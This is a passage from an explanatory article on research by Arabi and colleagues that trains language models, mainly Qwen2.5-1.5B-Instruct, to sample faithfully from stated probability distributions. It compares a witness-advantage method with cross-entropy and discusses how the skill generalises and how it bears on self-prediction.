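The formula gives no training signal when every draw in a group is the same, which matters for models like GPT-4o. If all ten draws are A, each gets 2 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.60, the mean is also −0.60, and subtracting it leaves zero. The model has to produce a B before training can reward one. With GPT-4o's gap of 14.75 nats, a B would appear in about one in 39,000 groups of 64 draws, and a main training run by Arabi and colleagues contained 2,400 groups. The small Qwen model they trained was badly wrong but had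 not collapsed to a single answer, so its success doesn't show that the method could fix a collapsed model. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its loss includes the probability of B even if the model never draws it.

### What training achieved

A main run had 600 steps and took about an hour on one GPU. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The top three rows give median excess TV, excluding the Zipf targets, and lower is better. The bottom two rows give test scores.

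| | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

The witness advantage removed 79% of the excess error on the training targets, 67% on new parameters and 36% on new families. Both test scores stayed within their margins of error. Cross-entropy was more accurate on the training families but slightly less accurate on new ones.

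The model's probabilities themselves improved. On the 27 training targets with few enough outcomes to compute the model's distribution exactly, the median TV fell from 0.37 to 0.09. For the coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, the model's probability of heads dropped from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still about eight times too high.

Poisson distributions remained difficult. On the hardest ones, training raised the average draw from a tenth of the correct mean to about half of it. The draws were also far too spread out, both before and after.

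Arabi and colleagues ran a separate experiment on tasks with at most six answers, closer to a simulated survey. They trained on 1,600 prompts that stated the probabilities for urns and international opinion questions. On test prompts of the same two kinds, training removed 80% to 92% of the excess TV. On book preferences, which were absent from training, it removed 61% to 72%. The trained model beat the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on every set. This time MMLU fell measurably, by 2.1 points, while IFEval stayed within its margin of error.

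In a third task, the prompt named a parent and its children and asked for a random pair of siblings, so the model had to work out the valid pairs before choosing one. Training removed 35% and 39% of the excess TV in two runs with equally likely pairs, and 47% when the prompt listed a different probability for each pair.

### A general skill or a set of habits?

A model could improve on new targets without learning to follow a stated distribution, by picking up habits that happen to suit many targets, such as preferring small numbers. To investigate this, Arabi and colleagues repeated the training with four sets of targets, each for the same number of steps. All prompts in this comparison used the format of the new-family test, which lists the valid outcomes.

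| Training set | Excess TV removed on new families |
|---|---|
| One geometric target | 33% |
| 16 geometric targets | 22% |
| Five families, 80 targets | 24% |
| Fifteen families, 240 targets | 33% |

The model trained on a single distribution mostly learned that distribution's shape, even though this training appears to work as well as training on 240. The model improved greatly on the logarithmic series, which starts at 1 and declines much like a geometric distribution, but it got worse on two of the five new families. Its samples also depended little on the stated parameter. It was accurate near its training value of p = 0.551, but at p = 0.155 its excess TV was 0.44.

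The model trained on 16 geometric targets did use the parameter, with excess TV between 0.02 and 0.11 on new values of p from 0.155 to 0.914. Training on five families improved sampling on all five new families, and training on fifteen lowered the error further on a typical target. Every run had the same number of steps, so the models trained on fewer targets were trained on each one more often, and the runs differ in repetition as well as variety.

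The opinion and urn tasks give better evidence that the model learned to use the numbers in its prompt. Before training, removing the stated probabilities made little difference. After training, the excess TV was 0.03 to 0.04 with the probabilities and 0.11 without them. Even 0.11 is well below the untrained model's 0.31, so training also improved the model's draws when it had to count the balls or estimate a country's opinions.

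The model trained on the original five families barely improved on new hypergeometric targets, which describe draws from an urn without replacement, when the prompt did not list the valid outcomes. Its excess TV went from 0.625 to 0.614, and its share of valid answers fell from 64% to 40%. The skill seems real for familiar kinds of target but inconsistent for others. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one small model.

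### Does better sampling bring better self-prediction?

Arabi et al., Jang et al. and Xiao et al. don't report asking their models to forecast their own answers before and after a repair. Arabi et al.'s experiments do hint that sampling and stating can improve separately. Training improved the 1.5B model's draws but not the lists it wrote under Verbalized Sampling, where its excess TV was 0.957, no better than the untrained model's 0.945 to 0.959.

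Even a clear improvement in forecasts would be hard to interpret, because a model's forecasts can become more accurate without the model learning anything about itself. Suppose a model always repeats the probability in the prompt when asked how often it will answer A, so on a 70/30 draw it forecasts 70%. If it answers A on every call, the forecast is 30 points too low. If training then gives it a perfect 70/30 split, the same forecast becomes correct.

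This problem doesn't arise where the trained model still makes errors. For the coin with a target of 0.5% heads, it puts 4.1% on heads. A model that copies the prompt would forecast 0.5%, while one with access to its own probabilities should forecast about 4%.
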